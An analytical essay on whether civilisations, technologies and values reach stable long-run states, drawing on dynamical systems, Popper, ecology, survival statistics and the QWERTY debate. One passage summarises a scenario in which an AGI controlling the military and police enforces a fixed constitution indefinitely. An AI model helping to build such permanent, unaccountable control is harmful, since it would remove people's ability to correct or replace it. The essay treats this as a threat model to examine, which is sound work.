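# Testing claims that technology, intelligence and civilisation settle into stable long-run states

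## What it means to say that a civilisation has an attractor

Several theories about the long-run future hold that civilisation will settle into one of a few stable conditions, such as a single world order, a permanently fixed set of values, a complete stock of technology, or extinction. Their defenders often borrow the word "attractor" from the mathematics of dynamical systems, the study of things that change over time according to a rule. Writers on civilisation use the word more loosely than mathematicians, who define it exactly, so two people who both think that civilisation has an attractor may hold contradictory views.

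### A system with two attractors

A dynamical system has a state and a rule. The state is a number, or a list of numbers, describing the system at one moment. The rule gives the speed and direction in which the state changes. Take a state consisting of a single number x, with the rule

dx/dt = x − x³

Here dx/dt is the rate at which x changes, so x rises when dx/dt is positive and falls when it is negative. The rate is zero at −1, 0 and 1, so a system exactly at one of those values stays there. Between 0 and 1 the rate is positive and x rises towards 1, while above 1 the rate is negative and x falls back towards 1. This makes 1 an attractor, a state that the system moves towards and returns to after a small push. The value −1 is an attractor for the same reason, but 0 is not, because a system that starts at 0.001 ends up at 1 and one that starts at −0.001 ends up at −1.

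An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all starting points from which the system ends up in that attractor. The basin of 1 is every positive number, the basin of −1 is every negative number, and 0 is the boundary between them.

Suppose the system has settled at 1 and something pushes it down by 0.5. At x = 0.5 the speed is 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375, so x climbs back towards 1, passing 0.99 after about 2.5 units of time. A push of 1.5 takes x to −0.5, on the far side of the boundary. The speed there is −0.375, so x continues down to −1 and stays there. The state at 1 is stable against a push of 0.5 but not against a push of 1.5, so a claim that a state is "stable" is incomplete unless it gives a size of push.

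An attractor can also be a cycle. If the state consists of two or more numbers, a system may settle into repeating the same series of states and return to that cycle after a small push. Predator and prey populations do this in some ecological models. A civilisation that kept collapsing and rebuilding in this way would be in a stable pattern, even though living conditions would not be stable.

### Convergence, lock-in and persistence

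A convergence claim is a claim that different starting points lead to the same end state. Under the rule dx/dt = 1 − x, for example, x approaches 1 wherever it starts.

A state is locked in, by contrast, if it was one of several possible outcomes and is now very hard to leave. The system with two attractors behaves this way, since an x that has settled at 1 could have settled at −1 if it had started on the other side of 0. Lock-in usually comes with path dependence, meaning that the outcome depends on the order of early events, which are often due to chance. The standard example is the economist W. Brian Arthur's model of competing technologies.

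Persistence means only that a state has lasted, for whatever reason, and it doesn't require an attractor. If the two-attractor system starts at 0.0001, x stays below 0.1 for about 7 units of time, nearly three times as long as the recovery from 0.5 took. Somebody who watched for 5 units would conclude that x was stable near 0, which is the system's only unstable resting point. A book on a table persists because nothing moves it, and if you push it, it stays in the new place.

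People confuse convergence, lock-in and persistence because all three describe something that stays the same for a long time. If history were rerun a hundred times with different small accidents, convergence would bring every run to the same end state, while lock-in would leave the runs in different states that then stayed different. So for any one feature of society, evidence for convergence is evidence against lock-in. We can't infer from persistence alone how the reruns would end.

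Reruns have to differ enough to cross any boundary between attractors. In the same small system, if every rerun starts between 0.5 and 0.9, every one ends at 1, and the system looks convergent even though it has another attractor at −1. We have only one run of a civilisation, which is a large part of why claims of this sort are hard to refute.

### The main claims

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. His singleton hypothesis is that life originating on Earth will eventually form one. He thinks this is more likely true than not, and his main evidence is the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international organisations. The trend is some evidence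 that civilisation is moving towards a singleton, but much weaker evidence that a singleton would be stable, because it can't show what would happen to one after a shock. Bostrom is more careful about stability, saying that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and mind control became good enough to stop internal challengers.

This hypothesis defines the end state very broadly. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that everyone adopts and enforces. Every path could lead to a singleton, but different paths could lead to completely different kinds. The hypothesis can thus be a claim about convergence in the number of powers at the top, while still allowing different paths to lock in different goals for the power that remains.

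Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, makes a second convergence claim, about technology. His technological completion conjecture is that, if research and development do not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Here the state is the set of capabilities a civilisation has, and the time is given only as "the long run". On this view, funding decisions affect which capabilities arrive sooner but not the final set. Bostrom allows that a rerun of history might have had its Industrial Revolution elsewhere, or only a slow trickle of invention instead. The conjecture could fail, he says, if some capability stayed out of reach however long people tried, or if some feasible technology was never developed even though research continued. He also thinks that what people do with the capabilities may well depend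 on the order in which they arrive, so the article combines convergence in the capabilities people obtain with path dependence in how they use them.

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill need something weaker than an attractor for their argument that the far future should dominate many of today's decisions. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) defines a "persistent state" as a set of fine-grained states the world could be in at a moment, such that once the world is in the set, the expected time before it leaves is extremely long. The world doesn't have to return to the set after a push, or be drawn into it from outside. An earlier draft used "attractor states" in its headings, but "persistent state" fits the definition better. Greaves and MacAskill's examples are the non-existence of humanity, the existence of humanity, and various futures under the control of a superintelligent AI. They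 use estimates of duration that range from a million years for a civilisation confined to Earth to ten trillion years for one spread across the Milky Way.

Because that definition uses expected lifetime, it can count a state as persistent even when the state will very probably end soon. A state with a 99% chance of ending within a century and a 1% chance of lasting 100 million years has an expected lifetime of about a million years, which is long enough to count as persistent for most purposes.

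The most detailed mechanism for lock-in comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which MacAskill restates in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025). In their scenario, a dominant power writes a constitution and trains an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, to understand and enforce it. The power gives the AGI authority over the military and the police, and stores copies in many places so that no accident can destroy them all. It periodically reloads the original to check that the working versions haven't drifted. Because a digital file can stay the same indefinitely, this arrangement avoids the change in aims that happens when human rulers die and their successors want other things.

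Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that such an institution could last for millions of years, perhaps trillions. They claim only that this is feasible, assuming that people learn how to give an AI the goals they intend and that no outside power can interfere. The stable state here is the set of goals that the institution pursues. An institution of this kind could preserve almost any goals, such as those of a liberal constitution or a theocratic one, so the argument, if it works, counts against convergence.

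MacAskill is wary of the term "lock-in" because it suggests that nobody can get out, whereas one of his central cases is a dictator who could change course but never wants to. He prefers to ask whether an effect could easily have gone otherwise, will last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's life, and will predictably change how good the future is. Forethought answers the objection that history so far has been constant flux by comparing civilisation to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves wildly while the wheel spins but still comes to rest in one slot. The ball stops because friction slows it and nobody pushes it again, so the analogy helps only if disturbances to civilisation also run out. The case therefore rests much less on the analogy than on MacAskill's argument that the disturbances will end. He argues that technology could end ageing, let rulers design their successors,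 exhaust the supply of disruptive inventions and leave no rival strong enough to intervene.

His more interesting idea is "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government secure for 10 years uses the time to make itself secure for 20 more, then for 40 more, and so on. If each step has a 95% chance of success (an invented figure), the government has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of completing twenty steps, by which point it has lasted about ten million years. If it instead faced a 5% risk of falling in every decade, its chance of lasting that long would be practically zero. The idea therefore depends on whether governments can really use each period of security to secure a longer one, and a regime's survival through its first decade or two is poor evidence on that question.

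The boldest convergence claim concerns how good society will become. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) quotes Bostrom as mentioning the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations "would over time asymptote to the optimal track". On this view, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of its possible value would go on to achieve something like 90%. The state here is the share of possible value that a society realises. The claim specifies no timescale, and it gives the best society a wide basin of attraction.

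*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that even if there is some convergence, we have no good reason to expect a single attractor. If an immortal dictator held all power, society would take whatever form he liked. He might learn what was morally best and not care, or deliberately avoid finding out. Several groups might also divide up the available resources, with only some of them aiming at what is best, and the total value achieved could then be anywhere from none to all of what was possible.

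Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) suggests that people may agree about morality today mainly because nobody has reflected on it very far. It compares them to two people who set out from the same spot. After ten metres they are still close together, whichever way each of them went, but after a hundred miles they may not be. This analogy treats reflection as at least partly a random walk, whereas a believer in convergence thinks there is a pull towards the truth strong enough to overcome the wandering. That disagreement is the crux, and the analogy can't settle it. The spread of liberal values over recent centuries can't easily settle it either, because, as Forethought points out, the spread may be one contingent wave, which another could have replaced if a different side had won the Second World War or the Cold War.

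### Which state, and how long to wait

Extinction is the most convincing example of a stable state, but even its stability depends on whether one is tracking humans or civilisation. Greaves and MacAskill call the chance of humanity re-evolving minuscule. But MacAskill also thinks that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation on Earth eventually. Human extinction would then leave Earth permanently without humans but only temporarily without civilisation.

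In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) discuss futures that continue the status quo, but concede that whether today's civilisation continues the status quo of a thousand or even twenty years ago is a matter of interpretation. The answer can differ for population, political order and technology, so anyone who claims that civilisation has an attractor must first specify which variables they mean.

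Bostrom notes that a closed system with a finite number of possible states must eventually settle into one of them or start repeating itself. That is true if the system is deterministic, but it could take an extremely long time. A civilisation described by just 100 yes-or-no features has about 10³⁰ possible states. If it changed once a year, it could go about 10³⁰ years without repeating a state, while the universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old.

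A related argument is that a drifting civilisation keeps changing until it happens to reach a stable state and then stays there, so over millions or billions of years it will probably end up in one. Tobias Baumann (2020), in *Chaos theory, attractors and longtermism*, objects that by the same reasoning, biological evolution should have brought the mix of animals and plants on Earth to an equilibrium or a regular cycle by now, but after billions of years it has done neither. He adds that an attractor can be reached from many starting points, but the world has only one, which may not lead to any attractor.

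The objection is strong against anyone who relies on elapsed time. It is weaker against Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, because their institution would act to keep a civilisation as it is, and nothing in evolution does this for an ecosystem. The objection also concerns the whole mix of species, and single features of life have behaved differently. Some species have changed very little over long periods, and flight has evolved in animals more than once.

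## Whether a claim about a whole civilisation can be refuted

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation could show it to be false. In *The Poverty of Historicism* he attacked historicism, his name for the idea that history follows laws of development towards a predictable destination. His main target was Marxism, but attractor claims about civilisation look a lot like historicism. His three main arguments weaken these claims to different degrees.

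### Popper's three arguments

Popper begins from the fact that human history happens only once, so a proposed law about it can't be tested on new cases the way scientists test other laws. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* quotes a passage in which he compares the historicist to somebody who has watched a single caterpillar and won't learn, however carefully they watch, that it will become a butterfly.

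This is right about any law whose only instance is the whole of history. Most attractor claims, though, rest on a mechanism that should also work in smaller systems. Suppose someone thinks a world government would be stable because surveillance would let it stop every rebellion. Then governments that watch their citizens closely should already lose power to coups and uprisings less often than similar governments that don't. Historians can check this, because there have been hundreds of states. The weak point is the inference from those states to a world government. A world government would have no neighbours to arm its rebels, but it would also lack the fear of neighbours that may help hold states together.

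The next argument is that a trend is not a law. A law describes what happens whenever certain conditions hold, while a trend has happened in one place over one period and lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. Popper's example is Marx's trend towards the accumulation of means of production, which we would hardly expect to continue in a rapidly shrinking population. Popper thought historicists lacked imagination because they never tried to think of conditions under which their favourite trend would disappear.

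In the two-attractor system described earlier, the rule dx/dt = x − x³ is the law, and a rise in x from 0.2 to 0.9 is a trend. Someone who knew only the trend would probably expect x to continue past 1, while the rule implies that it levels off there. Strictly, an attractor claim is about the rule, since it covers what the system would do from many starting points. The distinction between laws and trends therefore leaves the claim itself intact, but it greatly weakens the evidence people usually offer, which consists of trends such as the growth of political units from bands to nation states. We would have to know what drove that growth (perhaps cheaper transport or the advantage of size in war) before we could tell whether it leads to one world government or stops at five or six large blocs.

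The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives his best-known argument against historicism: no society can predict its own history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and no society can scientifically predict what it will come to know. Herbert Marcuse, reviewing Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* in *Historical Laws* (1959), thought Popper had declared the collapse of historicism too early. Hudelson argued in 1980 that Popper never showed that laws of social development could not exist.

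The conclusion is also too broad, because some features of the future may not depend on which discoveries people make. Bostrom gives the example of a traveller whose position after one hour is very hard to predict, although she will be at her destination after five. A convergence claim similarly predicts a later state without predicting the path to it. Bostrom adds that engineers can sometimes work out from known physics that a device is possible long before anyone can build it.

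The traveller example works because we already know where she is going and that she will keep going. Popper's argument is much stronger against the claim that no future discovery will disturb a state. MacAskill's case for lock-in, for instance, includes the possibility that civilisation runs out of disruptive inventions. To know that a regime was safe from every future invention, we would need either to know what those inventions were or to prove that none remained.

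### How a claim escapes refutation

Bostrom words the technological completion conjecture carefully, but it is almost impossible to refute because it has no deadline. If some important basic capability is still missing in the year 3000, a defender can say that people need more time to develop it. Bostrom does describe what would make the conjecture false, but both of his cases involve a capability that people never obtain, and nobody can observe at any particular date that they never will. The conjecture could therefore be false without anyone being able to find out. A 1960 forecast that the world's population would become infinite in November 2026 was far easier to refute because it gave a date.

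The claim also applies only if development efforts "do not effectively cease". A condition is acceptable in itself, and Popper thought that predictions in natural science typically take the form "if X takes place, then Y will take place". But such a prediction is hard to test when we can't check X separately from Y. If invention stopped for two centuries while a few laboratories stayed open, a critic would call this a counterexample and a defender would reply that efforts had "effectively" ceased. A defender could prevent this dispute by defining "effectively cease" beforehand, for example as world research spending staying below a tenth of its present level for fifty years.

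The end state is also loosely defined, so a defender can always decide that a missing capability was not "important" or "basic". The singleton hypothesis is even looser. So many arrangements would count as a singleton that it's hard to describe a peaceful and orderly future that clearly isn't one.

A claim with these features may well be true, but the facts so far give little reason to believe it, because almost any facts would have fit it.

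### What a testable version has to name

Five details would make an attractor claim testable. The example here turns the singleton hypothesis into a specific prediction, with invented figures.

1. **The variable.** The share of the world's military spending that the largest power controls.
2. **The boundary of the state.** A share above 80%.
3. **The time scale.** The share passes 80% by 2200 and stays there for 500 years.
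4. **The size of push it survives.** The loss of a third of the power's revenue, or the death of its whole leadership.
5. **The observation that would count against it.** A share still below 80% in 2200, or one that drops below 80% after a push of that size or less and hasn't recovered fifty years later.

Someone who believes in a coming singleton might reject all of these figures, which is fine if they supply others. People most often leave out the fourth detail, although economists have studied how bombed cities recover and so have some idea of what a push of a given size does. The fifth limits how long a defender can wait for a recovery. In the two-attractor system, an observer who gave up one unit of time after the push to 0.5 would have rejected a true claim, because x needed longer to recover.

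The full test would take nearly seven centuries, so a defender who thinks the pull towards a singleton has already begun should also predict how the largest power's share will change over the next thirty years. If the defender can't, because the pull might start later or be too weak to notice, then the claim can't be tested any sooner and Popper's complaint about the single process still applies.

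One failed prediction wouldn't necessarily refute the claim. In the nineteenth century, Adams and Le Verrier used Newton's theory to calculate where an unknown planet must be to explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and Galle found Neptune there. Popper counted this as a critical test that Newton's theory had passed. The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that if Galle had seen nothing, astronomers would have blamed the atmosphere or a hidden belt of asteroids and kept the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this convincing. Defenders of an attractor claim will make similar excuses, some of them good. Stating the five details in advance at least forces a defender to give up something definite, such as the date or the size of the push.

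### How ecologists judge stability

Ecologists have argued about stable states for decades, and they have the advantage of being able to run experiments. *Multiple "stable" states and the conservation of marine ecosystems* (Knowlton, 2004) traces the debate to 1969, when Richard Lewontin asked whether one habitat could support more than one stable community. In 1974 Sutherland gave an example from animals that settle on underwater plates. Whichever species arrived first kept out the larvae of the others, so the community's makeup depended on its history.

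Connell and Sousa replied in 1983 that nobody had properly documented a case of multiple stable states. Some of the supposed examples compared places with different physical conditions. In others, ecologists hadn't watched for long enough, or the difference lasted only because people kept disturbing the site. Connell and Sousa's best-known requirement is that a community must maintain itself through at least one complete turnover, in which every individual present at the start dies and is replaced. Sutherland's communities failed this test. The first settlers held their space while they lived, but nothing kept the community the same after they died.

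A complete turnover of a human population takes about a century. The Soviet Union lasted 69 years, too short a time to demonstrate stability by this standard, and many people who were alive at its founding outlived it. The objection about continuing disturbance also applies, since a government that survives only while a foreign power pays its army is not stable in its own right. It is less clear how to apply the turnover rule to the AI-run institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe, whose decision-maker is designed never to need a successor. One would have to count turnovers of something else, such as the hardware or the people living under the institution.

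*Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states* (Schröder, Persson and De Roos, 2005) applied the turnover rule to 35 experiments. The experimenters had used one of four methods: moving an environmental condition up and then down to see whether the system switched at different points, disturbing the system and watching for recovery, starting copies from different states, or starting identical copies and waiting for them to diverge by chance. Fourteen experiments were inconclusive, mostly because they were too short. Of the rest, 13 found alternative stable states and 8 found none.

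Ten of the 12 conclusive laboratory experiments found alternative stable states, but only three of the nine field experiments did. Constant conditions in the laboratory probably make such states easier to find. This is a concern for claims about civilisations, whose conditions are much more like those in the field. Schröder and colleagues also warn against inferring alternative states from observation alone. Ecologists had often cited abrupt shifts in the northern Pacific as jumps between states, until longer records showed that the shifts were part of a slow cycle.

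The University of Maine's *New paper on intertidal alternate states* describes an experiment that Menge, Bracken, Lubchenco and Leslie began in 1974 by clearing patches of the seaweed *Ascophyllum* from a rocky shore. A different seaweed, *Fucus*, took over the patches and still held them in 2013, despite frequent storms and a yearly supply of young *Ascophyllum*, which continued to dominate the shore beside them. The researchers report that the case meets all five criteria for an alternative state: the same location, the same environment, persistence for several generations, resistance to repeated disturbance, and an origin in a single disturbance. But several important species declined on that shore over the same period, most likely because of climate change, and the researchers say this makes the long-term outcome hard to predict. A system that meets every criterion for stability can still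 change later if the rule that governs it changes.

Slow recovery can also be hard to distinguish from a stable state. In the early 1980s a disease killed more than 95% of the sea urchin *Diadema* across most of its Caribbean range, and for nearly two decades there was little sign of recovery. Knowlton suggests that the urchins may have entered a second stable state, in which they were too far apart to breed successfully, or may have been recovering too slowly for anyone to measure. She thinks we may never have the data to tell which. Historians face the same problem with a region that is still poor two centuries after a collapse, and they can't run an experiment to find out.

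### How much a long record proves

Suppose that a state has lasted T years, and that its hazard rate, the chance per year that it ends, is a constant λ whose value we don't know. The chance of lasting T years with hazard λ is e^(−λT). If we started out treating every value of λ as equally likely (a flat prior), then by Bayes' theorem the probability density of λ after T years of survival is T e^(−λT). Averaging the chance of surviving t more years over that density gives

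P = ∫₀^∞ T e^(−λT) e^(−λt) dλ = T/(T + t)

A state that has lasted 300 years has a chance of 300/10,300, or about 3%, of lasting another 10,000. To have an even chance of lasting a given period, a state must already have lasted that long. To have a 95% chance, it must have lasted nineteen times as long, which here means 190,000 years. Our species has existed for roughly that long, but nearly all of that time passed before anyone had nuclear weapons or could engineer a virus, and nobody would be here to observe the outcome if our species had died out.

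Almost all of the 3% comes from the possibility that the hazard is far below 1 in 300 per year. If we knew it was exactly 1 in 300, the chance of another 10,000 years would be e^(−33.3), or about 3 in a thousand trillion.

Evidence from more societies helps. If ten independent societies share the same hazard and each has lasted 300 years, they have 3,000 years of survival between them, and the chance that any particular one lasts another 10,000 is 3,000/13,000, or 23%. Ten provinces of one empire are closer to a single case, since whatever brings down the empire may bring down all ten. The count must also include societies that failed. If an eleventh society with the same hazard collapsed soon after its founding, it adds almost nothing to the total years but lowers the chance to (3,000/13,000)², or about 5%. Leaving it out would overstate the chance by a factor of about four.

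The flat prior is also open to question, because it treats a hazard between 0.1 and 0.2 as a thousand times more likely than one between 0.0001 and 0.0002. Someone who doesn't know even the rough size of the hazard might prefer to give the same probability to each factor of ten, from 1 in 10 per year down to some lowest value. For the single society with its 300-year record, the chance of another 10,000 years is then 7% if the lowest value is 1 in 10,000, 53% if it is 1 in a million, and 71% if it is 1 in 100 million. Two people who agree completely about the history can therefore differ tenfold about the chance of survival, depending on the lowest value they choose. They can't use the record to choose this value, because a state with any of these very low hazards would almost certainly have survived 300 years.

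The hazard may not be constant, either. Suppose it is 1 in 300 today but halves every century, roughly as in MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity". The chance of lasting another 10,000 years is then 62%, and the chance of lasting forever is practically the same. If the hazard rises instead, perhaps because the state depends on a resource that is running out, the outlook is worse than any of these figures. We can't tell from a single survivor whether its hazard is rising or falling. We would need to know the ages at which many comparable states ended.

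Even those ages can mislead. Tarsney points out in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that if events come at a fixed but unknown rate, our estimate of the rate should fall the longer we go without one. Under the flat prior, the expected hazard after T years is 1/T, although the true hazard hasn't changed. Similarly, in a group of regimes with different constant hazards, the fragile ones fall first, so old regimes will fail less often than young ones even if no regime becomes more secure.

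### What small risks do to lasting effects

Tarsney uses a hazard rate to model how long the effects of an action last. In Tarsney's example, a philanthropist can spend $1 million either on public health in poor countries or on reducing the risk of human extinction. The public health spending would provide about 10,000 quality-adjusted life years, each equal to one year of healthy life. The spending on extinction risk aims at a state in which an intelligent civilisation exists somewhere in the part of the universe reachable from Earth.

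In the model, the far future begins 1,000 years from now, and the $1 million raises the probability that a civilisation exists then by p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Tarsney intends this estimate to be very pessimistic. He supposes that all human labour over the next thousand years could raise the probability of survival by only one percentage point, and $1 million buys about two trillionths of that labour.

The model then includes what Tarsney calls exogenous nullifying events, after which it no longer matters whether the philanthropist succeeded. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the money saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might evolve and build a civilisation anyway. If such events happen at an average rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). For a humanity that never leaves the Solar System, the expected value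 of the spending is

EV = p v ∫₀^(t_f) e^(−rt) dt

where v is the value of civilisation per year, which Tarsney puts at 6 billion quality-adjusted life years, and t_f is 500 million years, around the earliest time at which the Sun could make Earth uninhabitable. Unless r is tiny, the integral is close to 1/r, so a rate twice as high halves the value. Spending on extinction risk beats public health only if r is below about 0.000000012, or one nullifying event in 80 million years. Tarsney calls this threshold extremely demanding, though he notes that less pessimistic values of p and v would relax it a great deal.

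In his other version, humanity spreads to the stars at a tenth of the speed of light, and value grows with the number of stars reached, roughly as the cube of time. The threshold is then much easier to meet, at 0.000135 per year, or one event in about 7,400 years. Over part of the range, dividing r by ten multiplies the expected value by about ten thousand, because civilisation has ten times as long to spread and the volume it settles grows as the cube of that time. At any constant rate, the expected value added each year still falls towards zero eventually, because e^(−rt) comes to shrink faster than t³ grows. At one event per 100,000 years, nearly all the expected value comes from the next one or two million years.

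Tarsney doesn't estimate r, the annual rate of nullifying events, and history is little help. The chance of going 300 years without such an event is 96% if r is at the threshold of 0.000135, and 99.97% if r is one in a million. Three centuries without one therefore hardly favour either rate, although the expected value differs between them by a factor of tens of millions.

Tarsney also considers what happens if we are unsure of the rate. Suppose we give settlement of the stars a 1 in 1,000 chance and, if it happens, give a 1 in 1,000 chance to a rate of one in a million or lower. Spending on extinction risk then comes out at least 47 times better than spending on public health. As in the survival calculation, most of the result comes from the small chance of a very low rate. Tarsney is uneasy about this, and thinks the case for giving priority to the far future may depend on letting minuscule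 probabilities of enormous payoffs decide what we do.

Tarsney's 2020 draft of *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* calls the objection that our influence fades in this way "Weak Attractors". Tarsney expects r to be higher for reforms of institutions or values than for human survival, because later generations can undo a reform, or make the same reform themselves if we fail to. For example, if a campaign ends a bad law that parliament would have repealed fifty years later anyway, the campaign makes a difference for only fifty years, even if the repeal lasts for a million.

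### Searching the sky for end states

Nullifying events include the arrival of another civilisation in our part of the universe. Tarsney cites work in which plausible estimates of how often civilisations arise span more than 200 orders of magnitude. Astronomers have searched for such civilisations. One that captured most of a star's light, for example with a swarm of solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), would have to get rid of the energy as waste heat. The star would look faint in visible light and unusually bright in the mid-infrared, and so would a whole galaxy if the civilisation had spread through it.

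In 2015 Roger Griffith, Jason Wright and colleagues published a search of about 100,000 galaxies, using data from NASA's infrared space telescope WISE. They found none in which a civilisation could be turning more than 85% of the starlight into waste heat. Only 50 galaxies were bright enough in the infrared for a civilisation to be converting more than 50%, and dust warmed by young stars produces a similar glow. If every galaxy had the same independent chance of containing a civilisation above 85%, finding none in 100,000 would put that chance below about 3 in 100,000, with 95% confidence.

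That result counts strongly against the view that civilisations are common and usually end up using nearly all the light of their galaxies. It is very weak evidence about either part of that view separately. If civilisations arise in only one galaxy in a million, a survey of this size would probably find nothing even if every one of them came to use nearly all its galaxy's light. The survey would also have missed a civilisation that used 1% of its galaxy's light, or one that settled permanently on a single planet. Extinct civilisations give off no waste heat, so the result would be the same whether all civilisations had died out or all used little energy.

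Project Hephaistos, based in Sweden, searched about five million stars in our galaxy for partial Dyson spheres. In 2024 it reported seven candidates, all small red stars with more infrared light than expected. Within weeks, other astronomers noticed radio sources close to three of the seven and suggested that the extra infrared came from distant, dusty galaxies behind the stars. In 2025, sharper radio images of one of the three showed an active galactic nucleus, the bright region around a giant black hole at the centre of a galaxy. Background galaxies could also explain the other candidates, though the evidence is less direct. Even a genuine Dyson sphere would have shown a civilisation at only one moment, which would prove that a civilisation can reach that state but leave open whether it would stay there.

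## Historical cases of lock-in and how they are chosen

Astronomers have found no other civilisation, so people who think that technologies, institutions or values lock in mostly argue from human history. The case economists have examined most closely is the layout of the typewriter keyboard. It matters much less than a world government would, but economists have an exact model of how lock-in could happen and have argued for forty years about whether it did.

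### Arthur's model of competing technologies

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagined two new technologies, A and B, competing to replace an outdated one. People arrive one at a time, choose A or B, and keep it for good. Half are type R, who prefer A, and half are type S, who prefer B, but nobody knows the order in which they will arrive. Each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, perhaps because its makers learn how to improve it.

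The best-known version of the model dates from 1989. Puffert's *Path Dependence* lists its payoffs, which follow the formulas below, where n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already chosen technologies A and B, respectively.

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 10 + 0.1 n_A | 8 + 0.1 n_B |
| Type S | 8 + 0.1 n_A | 10 + 0.1 n_B |

At first every R chooses A and every S chooses B, so each arrival raises or lowers A's lead, n_A − n_B, by one with equal probability. An arriving S will choose A once 8 + 0.1 n_A is greater than 10 + 0.1 n_B, which happens when A leads by more than 20. From then on every new user chooses A and widens its lead. The same happens for B if it gets more than 20 ahead.

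By the standard theory of random walks, each technology wins half the time, and it takes 441 adopters on average (21²) for one of them to get 21 ahead. If A gets there after exactly 441, it has 231 users and B has 210, so the market shares look close although A has already won. A lucky early lead of only 10 raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 74%. Preferences also affect the odds. If type R started with a payoff of 12 from A instead of 10, B would need a lead of more than 40 to win over the Rs, and A would win about two-thirds of the time.

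All this depends on payoffs rising with use. If they fell instead, as they do for hydroelectric power once the best dam sites are taken, the leading technology would become less attractive and the market would end up evenly split, whatever order adopters arrived in. Arthur calls such a process ergodic, meaning that small early events average out. The payoffs must also keep rising, because both technologies may survive if the improvements run out and the payoffs level off.

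In another version of the model, everybody has the same preferences. A is worth 10 at the start and gains 1 for every ten users, while B is worth 4 and gains 3. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone after them, even though B would be better for a population of more than 30 users. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, and B would have been worth 31. Vergne points out in *Chance and necessity revisited* that this version involves no path dependence. Every rerun would end with A, so in the terms used here the outcome is convergence on the worse technology. The success of an inferior technology therefore doesn't by itself show that history could have gone another way.

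### The QWERTY keyboard

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, offered the keyboard as a real case of path dependence. Christopher Sholes rearranged the letters of his typewriter around 1872 because the metal bars that struck the paper kept jamming. By the start of the 1880s there were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival designs without such bars soon appeared. Some used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without bars began to offer QWERTY too.

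David's explanation starts with touch typing, which teachers developed in the late 1880s for Remington's QWERTY machines. A typist's skill was useful only on a matching keyboard. Offices therefore bought the machines that most typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that most offices had. Retraining a typist was expensive, while a manufacturer could change its keyboard cheaply, so manufacturers adopted QWERTY. David thought the industry had standardised on "the wrong system". He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival keyboard, patented in the 1930s, increased their speed enough to repay the cost within ten days.

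Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that there was "virtually no evidence" of QWERTY's inferiority. Their 1996 *Reason* article, *Typing Errors*, describes how they searched several national libraries for the Navy report before finding it with a group of Dvorak enthusiasts. The Navy had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak keyboards, and their average speed rose from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. Another 18 typists had extra training on QWERTY and gained 28%.

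The comparison was unfair, however. For the Dvorak group, the experimenters used each typist's first and last tests. For the QWERTY group, they used the averages of the first four and last four tests, which raised the starting speed and lowered the final one. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. According to Earle Strong, a professor who later ran his own trial, Dvorak, who owned the patent on his keyboard, conducted the Navy experiment himself.

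Strong's trial, for the US government's General Services Administration in the 1950s, had better controls. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of training on Dvorak, at four hours a day, to regain their old QWERTY speed. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, who improved faster. Strong concluded that retraining would never pay for itself.

This is good evidence against the ten-day claim, but Strong tested people who already knew QWERTY, and we would expect a high cost of switching if the keyboard were locked in. Testing whether the industry chose badly in the 1890s would require training beginners on different layouts. Dvorak's own book compares beginners, but it mixes pupils of different ages, abilities and schools. Puffert reports the ergonomics expert Donald Norman's estimate that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient than Dvorak, whereas the studies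 that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put the gap at 2% to 6% at most.

Liebowitz and Margolis also disputed a popular story that QWERTY won because of one typing contest in Cincinnati in 1888. They found newspaper reports of many other contests, including record speeds on a rival machine, the Caligraph. These reports refute the popular story but, as Puffert says, they hardly affect David's account, which depends on who taught touch typing. The feedback David described would have favoured QWERTY if typing schools mainly taught it, but would have been much weaker if the makers of other machines trained typists themselves. Liebowitz and Margolis suggested that makers could have done this but gave no evidence that they did so in the years that mattered.

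Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, conclude that the QWERTY layout itself was no accident of history. They examined about 600 letters, patents and other documents of Sholes and his partner James Densmore. They also report a test using Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, a book of about 145,000 words. Typing it on a QWERTY machine would use two neighbouring typebars in succession only 146 times, compared with 2,358 times with the Dvorak layout on the same machine, so QWERTY was an excellent solution to jamming.

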